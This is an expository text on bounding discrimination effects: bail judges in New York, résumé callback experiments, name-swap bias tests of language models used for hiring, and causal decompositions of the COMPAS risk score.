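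| Those releasing 85% | 24.8% to 39.8% | 31.3% to 46.3% | 2.9 to 8.3 |
| Those releasing 90% | 27.7% to 37.7% | 34.9% to 44.9% | 3.5 to 7.3 |

Judges who release 80% are enough to make the whole range positive. More lenient judges mainly help to fix the size of the effect.

### Extending the range to a single value

If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing, and each group's misconduct rate would be its exact risk. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from the judges it had. For each race, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates. The researchers then fitted a curve through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the group's risk.

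| Curve | Risk, white defendants | Risk, Black defendants | Discrimination, percentage points | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 | 62% |

The local linear curve gives more weight to judges whose release rates are close to 100%. Arnold and colleagues used it for their main estimate because it gave the lowest figure, and concluded that about two thirds of the gap was due to discrimination by their definition. To close it, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year, or detain that many more white defendants. By the same estimate, about 87% of judges treated Black defendants worse than equally risky white ones.

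The choice of curve matters more for who faces the discrimination. The local linear curve gives a larger gap between white and Black defendants among people who would commit misconduct than among people who would not, and the straight line gives the reverse.

### Objections to the extrapolation

The people whom even lenient judges detain may be unlike anyone they release. A curve fitted to released defendants could then miss a sharp rise in risk among those people. Arnold and colleagues tested their curves on an outcome they could calculate for everybody. They predicted each person's misconduct from recorded characteristics, such as the charge and earlier arrests, then extrapolated the average prediction as if they had it only for released defendants. The results were close to the actual average predictions for all defendants, although the estimate for white defendants was just outside the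 margin of error. This is reassuring about differences in recorded characteristics, but judges may detain people for reasons that are not in the records.

They also calculated how wrong the curves would have to be for discrimination to disappear. If white defendants' risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6%, or 17 percentage points higher. More than 90% of detained Black defendants would then have committed misconduct if released, compared with about 60% of detained white defendants.

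*Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) points out that the method also needs enough judges and enough cases per judge. Each judge's release rate is an estimate, and Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) warn in *Leniency Designs* that errors in these estimates can bias studies that rely on randomly assigned judges. Arnold and colleagues excluded judges with fewer than 100 cases. When they corrected for noise in the release rates, the estimates again ranged from 4.2 to 5.4 points.

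The extrapolation was much less stable when Arnold and colleagues changed the racial categories. The main analysis counts Hispanic white defendants as white. When they instead compared non-Hispanic white defendants with Black and Hispanic defendants together, the three curves gave 8.9, 21.3 and 11.2 points. All three estimates are positive, but the largest is more than twice the smallest.

### Dropping the extrapolation

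Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed the New York data without any curve. They calculated a separate range for each judge, as in the example of the three judges, and kept only the values that all the ranges allowed. This put the misconduct risk of white defendants between 28.1% and 39.2% and that of Black defendants between 32.3% and 43.5%. Discrimination was between 4.0 and 8.2 points, or roughly 60% to 120% of the gap in release rates. The share can exceed 100% because the bounds allow white defendants to be riskier than Black defendants, in which case judges should have released white defendants at a lower rate.

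The local linear estimate of Black defendants' risk is at the very top of this range, which is why it gives such a low figure for discrimination.

Each end of the estimated range is the highest or lowest of more than 150 limits, so the range is probably too narrow, as in the instrument problem. Kolesár and colleagues allowed for this in their 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.0 to 9.6 points. Even without the extrapolation, the data support the claim that judges treated Black defendants worse than equally risky white defendants. They do not show that this worse treatment explains two thirds of the gap, because 1 point, the low end of the interval, would explain only about 15% of it.

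### Were the cases really assigned at random?

Both analyses depend on cases being assigned to judges as if at random. New York rotates its bail judges among courtrooms and shifts, and defendants usually see a judge shortly after their arrest, so lawyers and police have little chance to choose one. Arnold and colleagues found that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Their test did not reject random assignment, but it came close for Black defendants (p = 0.10).

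Assignment is random only within a courtroom and shift, so they had to adjust for differences between shifts. Their adjustment assumes that a judge's leniency relative to colleagues is the same across courtrooms and periods. When they estimated the effects separately for each borough, their estimates of discrimination were between 4.6 and 5.2 points. When they also let each judge's leniency change over time, the estimates were between 2.7 and 4.6 points, but were too imprecise to rule out zero. Kolesár and colleagues worked from judges' rates that already included the original adjustment, so their analysis does not test it.

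The analysis also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This assumption would fail if, for instance, a high bail payment made released defendants more likely to return to court. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that found no separate effect of the bail amount, and note that bail judges make only the bail decision in a case.

A third problem is how to define misconduct. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, not the risk of a new crime. New arrests may also exaggerate Black defendants' risk if police are quicker to arrest them, and the method would then understate discrimination. Counting only missed court dates as misconduct gave an estimate of 5.1 points, slightly higher than the main one.

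### What produces the gap

Arnold and colleagues used a model of judges' decisions to look for causes. Their results suggest that judges apply a stricter standard to Black defendants. Among the people judges only just decided to release, 65% of white defendants and 58% of Black defendants would commit misconduct. Outcome tests are meant to detect differences at this margin.

The model also attributes some of the gap to statistical discrimination, in which judges use accurate predictions that differ by race. In a simulation that raised Black release rates until judges applied the same standard to both groups, discrimination went from 4.7 points against Black defendants to 4.2 points against white defendants. The gap reversed because, by the model's estimates, judges have less precise information about Black defendants and so release more of those who would commit misconduct. These results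 require much stronger assumptions about how judges think than the bounds do.

An algorithm can produce the same kind of gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, examined an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, it recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants. This difference accounted for 77% of the observed racial gap in its recommendations.

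### Predicting the effect of a new policy

Records that help answer one question can be almost useless for another. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make the strictest 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%, and asked what share of the additional people released would commit misconduct. Random assignment alone allows any answer from 0% to 100%, because the strict judges could fill their quotas with people whom no judge currently releases.

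To narrow the range, they assumed a limit on how often the two groups of judges would disagree, based on data from an appeal court in São Paulo where several judges rule on the same case. If strict judges would detain at most 2.5% of the Black defendants whom lenient judges release, between 45% and 58% of the additional Black defendants released would commit misconduct. This result depends on whether New York bail judges agree about as often as Brazilian appeal judges do.

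*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to tell whether an algorithm would make better decisions than people when outcomes are observed only for the cases people selected. It derives ranges for certain measures of error when decision-makers know things that are not in the records. Getting a single value requires two assumptions: among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision is unrelated to the outcome, and everyone has some chance of being selected. In bail hearings, the first fails if a judge learns something relevant from a defendant's manner, and the second is doubtful for charges such as murder, for which New York judges almost always deny bail.

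## Fake-résumé experiments: how many employers discriminate, and which ones

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real job vacancies and randomly give each one a name common among white people or one common among Black people. Because of this randomization, no hidden common cause can link the name to the employer's response. The difference in callback rates therefore gives the average effect of the name as a single value, apart from sampling error.

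Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. They applied to vacancies in Boston and Chicago, sending each one two applications with white names and two with Black names. Employers called back 9.4% of the white-named applicants and 6.3% of the Black-named ones.

A gap of 3.1 points could come from a few employers who never call Black applicants or from a slight bias at almost every employer, so a regulator deciding which employers to investigate needs to know more than the size of the gap.

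### The smallest share that fits an average gap

Suppose employers call back 10% of white-named applications and 6% of Black-named ones. A job's gap is its chance of calling back an application with a white name minus its chance of calling back the same application with a Black name. The average gap here is 4 points. No job's gap can exceed 100 points, so if only 3% of jobs favoured white names, the average gap could be at most 3 points. At least 4% of jobs must therefore discriminate against Black applicants.

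The share of jobs that discriminate is 4% if 4% of jobs call back every white applicant and no Black applicants, 6% call back everyone and 90% call back nobody. It is 100% if every job calls back white applicants with a probability of 10% and Black applicants with a probability of 6%. Both cases produce callback rates of 10% for white applicants and 6% for Black applicants, so an experiment that sent one application to each job could not tell them apart, however many jobs it covered.

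### What more résumés per job reveal

The two populations produce different callback patterns when two white and two Black applicants apply to each job. In the first, 4% of jobs call back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, compared with fewer than 1% (0.10² × 0.94²) in the second.

Sending several applications to each job also lets researchers estimate the average squared gap. They split a job's four applications into two pairs, each with one white and one Black name, and score each pair 1 if only the white applicant got a call, −1 if only the Black applicant did, and 0 otherwise. They then multiply each job's two scores and average the products over all jobs. If a job's callbacks are independent, the average product equals the average squared gap, because chance differences in one pair are unrelated to those in the other.

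This gives a better bound. If a share s of jobs accounts for the whole 4-point average, those jobs have an average gap of 0.04/s. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average squared gap over all jobs is at least s × (0.04/s)², or 0.0016/s. Rearranging gives

share of discriminating jobs ≥ (average gap)² / (average squared gap)

| Jobs that discriminate | Average gap | Average squared gap | Lower bound |
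|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of jobs, each with a 100-point gap | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 20% of jobs, each with a 20-point gap | 0.04 | 0.008 | 20% |
| All jobs, each with a 4-point gap | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 100% |

The bound equals the true share here only because all the discriminating jobs within each row have the same gap. If their gaps differ, or if some jobs favour Black names, the bound is still valid but lies below the true share.

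In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) estimated that the callback gaps in Boston and Chicago had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across jobs. Since the average gap was 3.1 points, the average squared gap is 0.082² + 0.031², or about 0.0077, which implies that at least 12.5% of the jobs discriminated. The average gap alone would imply only that at least 3.1% did.

### Using everything the callbacks reveal

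Kline and Walters define a discriminating job as one whose callback probabilities for the two groups differ. They assume that each callback is an independent draw from the job's probability for that group. This would fail if, for example, employers stopped reading once they had found a good applicant. They checked for such dependence in two experiments and found that neither the racial mix of the other applications to a job nor the order in which the applications arrived detectably changed an applicant's chances.

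Under these assumptions, a job that receives two white and two Black applications can respond in nine ways, because it can call back zero, one or two applicants of each race. The frequencies of these nine responses determine eight averages over all jobs, including the average white callback probability, the average of its square, and the average product of the white and Black callback probabilities. Four applications of each kind would determine 24 such averages. The more averages the data determine, the fewer distributions of callback probabilities across jobs remain possible.

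Kline and Walters calculated the smallest possible share of discriminating jobs in each of three experiments. They laid a fine grid over all combinations of white and Black callback probabilities and treated the share of jobs at each grid point as an unknown. A linear programme then maximised the share of jobs at points where the two probabilities are equal, while still reproducing the callback data.

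| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Callback rates | Jobs that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago, 2004 | 1,112 | 4 | white 9.4%, Black 6.3% | at least 13%, all against Black applicants |
| US college graduates, 2015 | 2,305 | 4 | white 18.0%, Black 15.4% | at least 36%, including at least 17% against Black applicants |
| Mexico City, 2014 | 799 | 8 | women 13.8%, men 10.8% | at least 21%, including at least 14% against men and 6% against women |

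The first bound is hardly better than the 12.5% from the simple formula. The programme improves the bound much more in Mexico City, because discrimination against men at some jobs largely cancels out discrimination against women at others in the average gap.

The 36% is uncertain because it includes at least 15% of jobs that seem to favour Black applicants. Even if no job favoured them, sampling error would produce results this strong about one time in eight (p = 0.12). Kline and Walters suggest using the 17% instead.

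There is no useful upper bound on the share of jobs that discriminate. Under the definition used, a job that calls back 10% of white applicants and 9.99% of Black applicants discriminates, and no experiment of this size could rule out gaps that small.

### Which jobs discriminate

An employer that calls back both white applicants and neither Black one may not be discriminating, because a fair employer could do the same by chance. A fair employer that calls back two of the four applicants is equally likely to choose any of the six possible pairs, so it picks the two white applicants one time in six.

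In Boston and Chicago, at least 44% of the jobs that called back exactly two applicants discriminated, according to the linear programme, so at most 56% were fair. A sixth of the fair jobs would have called back the two white applicants by chance, which is at most about 9% of all the jobs with two callbacks. The reported results imply that about 33% of the jobs with two callbacks called back the two white applicants. At most 9 in every 33 of these jobs were therefore fair, so at least 72% discriminated.

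The figure is higher for the 2015 experiment. Kline and Walters report that at least 85% of the jobs that called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant discriminated against Black applicants.

The 85% lower bound is uncertain because the calculation treats the estimated callback frequencies as exact. Kline and Walters also fitted a simpler model to the same data, in which some jobs do not discriminate and the rest all discriminate equally strongly. In that model, 17% of all jobs discriminate, as do 62% of those that call back only the two white applicants. The model's predictions match the callback frequencies to within sampling error, so the experiment is also compatible with a figure well below 85%.

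Both percentages also depend on what other employers did. If no employer in the market discriminated, every such job would have called two white applicants by chance. An employer could reasonably object to being judged partly on its competitors' behaviour, but Kline and Walters propose the method for deciding whom to investigate, which requires less certainty than a verdict. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the Supreme Court faced the separate problem of whether a percentage for a group can settle one person's case.

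Four applications per job are too few to catch many discriminators. If a regulator investigated only jobs with at least an 80% probability of discriminating, it would make almost no false accusations but would also miss nearly every discriminating job. Kline and Walters calculate that with ten applications per job, the regulator could detect 7% to 10% of the discriminating jobs while wrongly investigating fewer than 0.2% of the others.

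### Large companies

A company with many vacancies is easier to assess than a single job. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They applied to up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent four white-named and four Black-named applications to each vacancy. On average, companies contacted Black-named applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than white-named applicants. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost.

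Each company's average gap is point identified, so the only uncertainty about it is sampling error. To decide which companies to flag, Kline and colleagues needed to know how many had no gap, but they could only bound that number. A company without a gap is as likely to have a high p-value as a low one, so the number of high p-values limits how many such companies there can be. They estimated that at most 39% of the companies had no gap. Using that limit, they flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of the 23 to be a mistake. With a much more cautious limit, they still flagged 20.

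A company's gap could still come from only a few of its branches. Kline and colleagues used the simple formula to put a lower bound on the share of jobs where employers discriminated against Black names. The average gap across jobs was 2.0 points and the standard deviation was 7.3, so the share was at least 7%. At the 23 flagged companies it was at least 20%, so a typical one discriminated in 25 or more counties. The true shares may be well above these bounds, partly because a vacancy that was already filled counts as fair if nobody got a call.

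A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023), sorted 97 of the companies into four grades. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants. Kline and colleagues chose the grades so that only about 5% of pairs of companies would be in the wrong order, which is why there are so few.

### Does changing a name change race?

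The experiments vary names, and an employer might take a name such as Lakisha as a sign of a poor family rather than of race. Kline and Walters reply that US courts would probably treat the use of such names as a pretext for discrimination whatever the employer's reason. The data from the large companies are also some evidence against the class explanation. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, and contact rates did not differ significantly between the names in any of the four groups. If employers cared mainly about class, contact rates would probably vary between names, unless employers associate all the Black names with the same class.

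A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes three responses. In 2011 James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause, since an experimenter can change that. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow argued in 2016 that race is a bundle of components, some of which can be changed separately. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the counterfactual approach altogether.

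Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem goes beyond what experimenters can manipulate. In this view, discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it. To call an action discriminatory, people need an account of the social practices that make race what it is and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those practices, and a difference in callback rates provides neither.

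Under Kline and Walters's definition, an employer who favours Black applicants for a job discriminates in the same sense as one who favours white applicants. Whether the two are equally wrong is a moral and legal question that callback rates cannot settle, for instance if the first employer is trying to make up for decades of excluding Black workers.

Defenders of the experiments can point out that the causal definition of discrimination has support in the courts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise that definition in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), but they acknowledge that some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment as an outcome caused by race. A more modest defence is that the effect of the name is well defined, whatever race is. Researchers can send the same application under two names, and employers do respond differently, even if people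 disagree about what to call the difference.

Bounds help only if the effect is well defined, because an interval describes uncertainty about the value of a quantity whose meaning is already agreed. In the résumé experiment that Bohren, Hull and Imas reported, the estimated effect when only the name changed differed from the effect when the work history changed with it. Someone who wants to know "the effect of race" has to choose which of these they mean, and more data would not settle that choice. Using an interval wide enough to include both estimates would confuse a disagreement about meaning with a shortage of evidence.

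Researchers can still compute a separate range for each reasonable definition. If every range lies on the same side of zero, the dispute over definitions affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

### Name swaps in language models

Many employers now use software to screen applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

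Language models are easier to test than human recruiters because a tester can submit the same application twice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings, identical except for a white or a Black name. For each application, the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. They turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so a model should give the same answer each time. This let them observe both potential outcomes for every application, which is impossible with a human employer who has already seen it once.

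With the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, only the white name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name did in 443. The average effect is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the gap at big American companies, which they put at 1.6 points, but Kline and colleagues' main figure for that gap is also 2.1.

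The name changed the model's answer in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. The model's acceptance rates were about 92% for white names and 90% for Black names. From those two rates alone, we could have concluded only that the name changed the answer in between 2% and about 18% of pairs.

None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A small average gap can hide many changed answers. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b had a gap of only 0.16 points, but swapping the names changed its answer in 12% of pairs. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race, since replacing one white name with another might also change the answer. A test with two white names would show how often that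 happens.

These effects are point identified for one model, one set of instructions and one form of answer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether a model was asked to rate applications or rank them mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics. The same summary mentions earlier tests that found models favouring white names. We can therefore learn about an employer's system only from a test that uses that employer's instructions.

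Even then, the effect on who gets the job may not be point identified. Suppose an employer had used GPT-3.5-turbo to screen the applications above, rejected everyone who got a no, and passed the rest to a recruiter who ignored names. In most pairs both names got the same answer, so the name would not affect the final decision. The recruiter might have hired all or none of the applicants in the 953 pairs where only the white name got through, and all or none in the 443 pairs where only the Black name did. The effect of a white name on being hired could therefore be anywhere from −1.8 to +4.0 percentage points. If the recruiter hired, for example, 10% of each group, the effect would be +0.2 points. If the recruiter also reacted to names, almost any effect would be possible.

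Some employers may use a language model to summarise applications for a person or another model to assess. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly a million résumé summaries that four models wrote when given different applicant names. Changing the name hardly affected the facts in the summaries but did affect the evaluative language, mostly in the most extreme cases. When a language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name made the decisions less stable in both directions, without consistently favouring one group. An audit that measured only the average gap between groups could miss these effects.

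## The COMPAS risk score: bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects of race, age and sex

American courts use COMPAS, a program from Northpointe (now Equivant), to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Outsiders cannot test it by submitting the same case under two names, as they can with a language model, because they have only its output. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published records from Broward County, Florida, that give each defendant's risk score, from 1 to 10, along with race, sex, age, number of earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. ProPublica also checked who reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk score. Among people who did, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low-risk score.

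Error rates like these show a disparity but not its causes. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, tried to split the gap in scores by cause. In their version of the data, about 49% of Black defendants scored above 5, compared with 23.5% of everyone else.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Let A be 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for anyone else, let Y be 1 for a high score, and let M be the defendant's criminal record. As in the hiring example, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome a person would have as a Black defendant with the record they would have had otherwise. The three parts are:

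- direct effect = P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)
- indirect effect = P(Y(0, M(1)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)
- spurious effect = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)

The direct and indirect effects concern defendants who are not Black. The direct effect is the change in their share of high scores if they were Black but their records stayed the same. The indirect effect is the change if only their records became what they would have been had they been Black, for example because police arrest Black people more readily.

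The spurious effect is the gap in scores that would remain between Black and non-Black defendants if everyone got the score they would get as a non-Black defendant. This gap must come from other differences between the groups. For example, if Black defendants are younger on average and younger people get higher scores, Black defendants will have higher scores on average even if race has no effect on them.

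The raw gap in scores equals the total effect of race on Black defendants plus the spurious effect. The total effect splits into a direct and an indirect part.

### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A score is counterfactually fair if, for every group a and every set of recorded characteristics x,

P(Y(1) = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | A = a, X = x)

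The definition requires that people from one group with the same recorded characteristics would be just as likely to get a high score if they had belonged to the other group. It allows for changes in those characteristics that would result from belonging to the other group. For example, if a white defendant would have had a longer criminal record as a Black defendant, the definition uses the longer record.

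This standard comes close to the question a defendant would ask, but data usually cannot answer it, even when the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes. Plečko and Bareinboim show this with a company that pays people by performance and also gives men a bonus. Suppose each employee has some level of talent, which varies symmetrically around zero. A woman's performance equals her talent. Pay is performance plus 1 for men, plus some luck. The models differ only in how talent affects men:

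- in model 1, a man's performance is his talent minus 1
- in model 2, a man's performance is minus his talent, minus 1

Because talent is symmetric around zero, both models produce exactly the same spread of performance and pay among men. They also have the same causal graph. But they disagree about what would happen to a woman whose performance is 1.5 if she were a man (leaving out luck):

| | Performance as a woman | Performance as a man | Pay as a woman | Pay as a man |
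|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Only model 1 is counterfactually fair. In model 2, the talent that helps a woman would hold back a man. No amount of data could rule this out, odd as it looks, because nobody's performance is ever observed both as a woman and as a man. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the problem arises whenever the attribute affects the outcome through a mediator. Averages over a whole group do not have this problem, and in both models the average effect of sex on women's pay is zero.

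Model 1 also shows a weakness in the standard. Men earn 1 more than women who perform equally well, which is a direct effect of sex. But women perform better by the same amount, so the two effects cancel for every employee and the company passes the test.

### Bounds for people with a given record

Kusner and colleagues suggested ways around the problem, such as using only variables that the attribute does not affect or assuming a specific mathematical form for the model. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, found exactly what causes it and bounded the effect instead, assuming no hidden common causes.

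In an invented example, 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants have few earlier offences. The share with high scores depends on race and record:

| | Few earlier offences | Many earlier offences |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 20% | 60% |
| Black defendants | 30% | 70% |

For white defendants as a whole, the effect of being Black has a single value. 36% of them get high scores and 52% would if they were Black, an effect of +16 percentage points. For white defendants with few earlier offences, the effect depends on what their records would have been if they were Black. The data cannot determine this, because it requires the probability that a person has one record and would have had some other record as a member of the other group. Wu, Zhang and Wu prove that this probability makes the effect unidentifiable if and only if the description of the person includes something that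 the attribute affects and that affects the decision, as the criminal record does here.

Their bounds let this term take any value. If all the white defendants with few offences would still have had few had they been Black, 30% of them would have got high scores. If all of them would have had many, 70% would have. In fact, 20% of them get high scores, so the effect is between +10 and +50 percentage points.

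Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, obtained narrower bounds by listing response types and solving a linear programme, as in the instrument problem. Of every 100 white defendants, 60 have few earlier offences and 40 have many. If everyone were Black, only 45% of people would have few. At most 45 of the 60 would then still have few, and at least 5 would, because the other 40 defendants could make up no more than 40 of the 45. Between 40% and 67% of the 60 would have high scores, so the effect for them is between +20 and +47 points.

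Narrower bounds can change the verdict. Both papers call a decision fair if the whole range of possible effects is within some threshold, unfair if the whole range is beyond it, and uncertain otherwise. In one simulated group, with a threshold of 0.1, the 2019 bounds from *Counterfactual Fairness* were −0.44 to −0.02, so the verdict was uncertain. Wu and colleagues narrowed them to −0.08 to −0.02, which made the decision fair. For one group in census data on income, the bounds narrowed from 0.05 to 0.29 to 0.15 to 0.19, which changed the verdict from uncertain to unfair.

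Wu and colleagues' method also bounds effects through any chosen set of causal paths, such as the effect of sex on income through education alone, and it allows for hidden common causes. In a simulation with a hidden common cause, the bounds contained the true effect in all four groups they examined. But each interval was exactly 1 wide and included zero, so none showed whether the effect was positive or negative.

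Bounds can also guide the design of a score. Wu, Zhang and Wu adjusted a classifier that predicted income so that both bounds on the effect of sex stayed within 0.05 of zero. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 69%, compared with 67% for a classifier that used only variables unaffected by sex.

### Counting the people harmed along each path

A direct effect is an average, so it can hide that the direct path harms some people and helps others. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the share of people harmed directly, indirectly and in total. Its examples come from medicine and education, but the reasoning also applies to risk scores.

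The three shares need not add up. Yan and colleagues describe a population in which the direct path harms half the people and the indirect path makes up for it, while the reverse happens to the other half. Each path harms 50% of people, but nobody is worse off overall.

As in the hiring example, the average effect doesn't determine how many people are harmed. If 25% of white defendants get high scores and 31% would if they were Black with the same records, the direct effect is 6 points, but the change of race could harm anywhere from 6% to 31% of them. Yan and colleagues show that calculating such bounds separately for groups with similar background characteristics, then averaging the results, can narrow them. They assume that no hidden common cause links the treatment, the mediator and the outcome after adjusting for these characteristics.

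### The intervals for race, age and sex

Rho and colleagues used an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference to find a causal graph for COMPAS instead of assuming they knew it. The algorithm tests which variables remain correlated when others are held constant and finds the graphs that could produce that pattern. It usually leaves several possible graphs, and they chose one by ruling out arrows they considered impossible, such as one from criminal record to race.

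They reduced every variable to two values, including race (Black or not), age (under or over 30), earlier offences (up to two, or more) and score (up to 5, or higher). They then drew 4,000 populations with a version of Zhang and colleagues' sampling method, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results for each effect.

The table gives the intervals for being Black rather than not, over 30 rather than under, and male rather than female. The direct and indirect effects are for people in the first group of each pair.

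| Attribute | Raw gap | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Age | −0.202 | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
| Sex | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

Rho and colleagues report the direct effect of age as +0.033 to +0.451, because they calculated what would happen if people over 30 were younger. The table reverses the sign so that the three effects add up to the raw gap. In their text, they give a different interval, −0.235 to +0.001, for what would happen if people under 30 were older. Both intervals suggest that older defendants get lower scores than younger defendants with the same record. The second barely includes zero, so the paper's conclusion that age has a negative direct effect is less certain for younger defendants.

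### How much rests on the graph

The race interval is narrow because the learned graph has no arrow from race to criminal record or to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and hidden common causes account for the entire gap. The spurious effect then equals the raw gap, which can be calculated directly from the data. Its interval, 0.235 to 0.277, is about as wide as an ordinary confidence interval for the raw gap with some 7,000 defendants, roughly the size of ProPublica's main file. The interval reflects sampling error but not uncertainty about the graph.

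Rho and colleagues write that a non-Black person would be 23 to 27 percentage points more likely to get a high score if they had been Black, solely through spurious paths. But their graph implies that changing this person's race would not change the score. They also report that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, which follows from the same graph.

There are good reasons to doubt that the missing arrows should be left out. In an introductory example, the same paper draws an arrow from race to criminal record, because a biased judge may be stricter with Black defendants. It also suggests that the hidden common cause could be a defendant's zip code. But a person's current zip code cannot have caused their race, while race can affect where people are able to live. That would be an arrow from race to zip code, and any resulting effect of race would count as indirect.

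If we allow race to affect the score and also allow hidden common causes of any strength, the data constrain the effects much less. The share of Black defendants who would have had high scores had they not been Black could be anything from 0 to 1. The total effect of race on them would lie between −0.51 and +0.49, and the spurious effect between −0.24 and +0.77.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, reached very different results from the Florida data with a graph they drew themselves. It has arrows from race to earlier offences and to the charge, as well as to the score, and treats age and sex as correlated with race through unrecorded history. It assumes no other hidden common causes, so each effect has a single value. They compared non-white with white defendants:

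| Source of the gap | High-risk predictions, points | Actual reoffending, points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Indirect, through the criminal record | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |

Here only about a fifth of the gap in predictions is spurious. The groups and the definition of a high score differ a little from those in the 2025 paper, but most of the disagreement comes from the different arrows in the causal graphs. The 2025 interval alone doesn't show that a reasonable change of graph could shift most of the gap from one type of effect to another.

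The direct effect of 6 points is direct only in the sense that it does not pass through the recorded mediators. According to ProPublica, the COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, so the effect probably comes from answers that the public data omit, such as whether a defendant's parents had been in prison.

### How much rests on the two-value coding

Reducing a variable to two values can create links between variables. Suppose defendants of any race get a high score if they have more than five earlier offences, and not otherwise. Suppose also that, among defendants with more than two, 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants have more than five. An analyst who records only whether someone has more than two offences will find a 20-point racial gap in the rate of high scores among people with apparently identical records. The analyst could mistake this gap for a direct effect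 of race or for the effect of a hidden common cause.

The race variable puts white and Hispanic defendants in the same group, and Rho and colleagues note that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results.

Some of the findings on sex may also come from coding the record in two categories. Rho and colleagues found that being male would probably raise the score for women with at most two earlier offences and probably lower it for women with more than two, although two of the four intervals behind this pattern include zero. In their graph, sex affects the score only through the record. Changing a woman's sex can therefore only move her up from the lower category, move her down from the higher one, or leave her where she is, so much of the reversal would appear whatever the data were.

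The zero direct effect of sex is not evidence that COMPAS is fair either. Critics cited in the paper argue that COMPAS overstates women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. If they are right, a score that took sex into account would treat women better.

### Why a 95% interval is not a sharp bound

The intervals above leave out the most extreme 5% of sampled values, and the prior affects which values those are.

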